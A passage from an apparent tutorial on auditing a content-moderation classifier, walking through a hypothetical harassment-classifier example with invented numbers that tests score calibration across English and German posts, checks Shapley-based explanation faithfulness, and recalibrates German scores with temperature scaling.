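No established standard covers auditing a score and an explanation together. The procedure below combines the tests from the earlier sections, using a hypothetical harassment classifier with invented numbers as an example.

The auditor starts with 2,000 flagged posts that people have labelled, 1,600 in English and 400 in German.

| Posts | Number | Average score | Correct flags |
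|---|---|---|---|
| English, high scores | 800 | 0.95 | 94% |
| English, lower scores | 800 | 0.70 | 71% |
| German, high scores | 200 | 0.95 | 73% |
| German, lower scores | 200 | 0.70 | 57% |

With one bin for high scores and one for lower scores, the ECE is 0.01 for English posts but 0.175 for German posts. Chance can't explain the German result, since the margin of error on the 73% is about six percentage points. The score is poorly calibrated for German posts, even though the ECE over all posts is 0.035, which looks acceptable.

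Before testing the explanation, the auditor records the quantity it explains, which here is the log-odds of harassment from the classifier in use, before any recalibration. The explanation highlights the three words with the largest Shapley values, and the auditor tests it by replacing words with neutral ones. The auditor also decides in advance that the explanation passes only if replacing the highlighted words lowers the log-odds at least three times as much as replacing three random words. This must hold for both correct flags and false alarms.

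| Posts (100 of each) | Average fall, highlighted words | Average fall, random words | Posts where random words did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, correct flags | 2.6 | 0.4 | 6 |
| English, false alarms | 2.4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| German, correct flags | 2.5 | 0.4 | 7 |
| German, false alarms | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The explanation passes in all four groups. Swapping the account names changes the log-odds by only 0.1 on average, so the highlights aren't missing a reliance on who wrote the post. In the last column, explanations fail about as often in German as in English, so posts with bad scores aren't especially likely to have bad explanations.

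Faithful explanations are most useful for false alarms. In many of the German false alarms, the explanation highlights "Rat", which means "advice" in German but looks like an English insult. The word is a poor reason to remove the post, but the highlight accurately shows why the classifier flagged it and what the developer should fix.

Next, the auditor recalibrates the German scores on a separate labelled sample. A temperature of 3 turns 0.95 into 0.73 and 0.70 into 0.57. These values match the observed frequencies. A single temperature for all posts would have worked poorly, because the English scores hardly need correcting.

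The auditor then repeats the explanation test. In log-odds, the temperature divides every German attribution and every fall by 3, so the same words stay highlighted and the explanation still passes. In probability, the result can change. For a German post that originally scored 0.95, a replacement that lowered the log-odds by 2.5 before recalibration also lowered the score by 0.34. The same replacement now lowers the score by only 0.19, so an auditor with a fixed pass mark of 0.25 in probability would wrongly conclude that recalibration had made the explanation less faithful.

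The platform should stop showing moderators a score of 0.95 on German posts, because 54 of the 200 posts with that score were false alarms, compared with the 10 expected if the score were calibrated. It can show 0.73 instead and keep the highlights, with a label such as "words that raised the score" so that moderators don't take them as proof of harassment. If the platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.9, all these German posts will go to a moderator first once their scores are recalibrated. If the score had passed its check and the explanation had failed, the platform could have kept the score and dropped the highlights.
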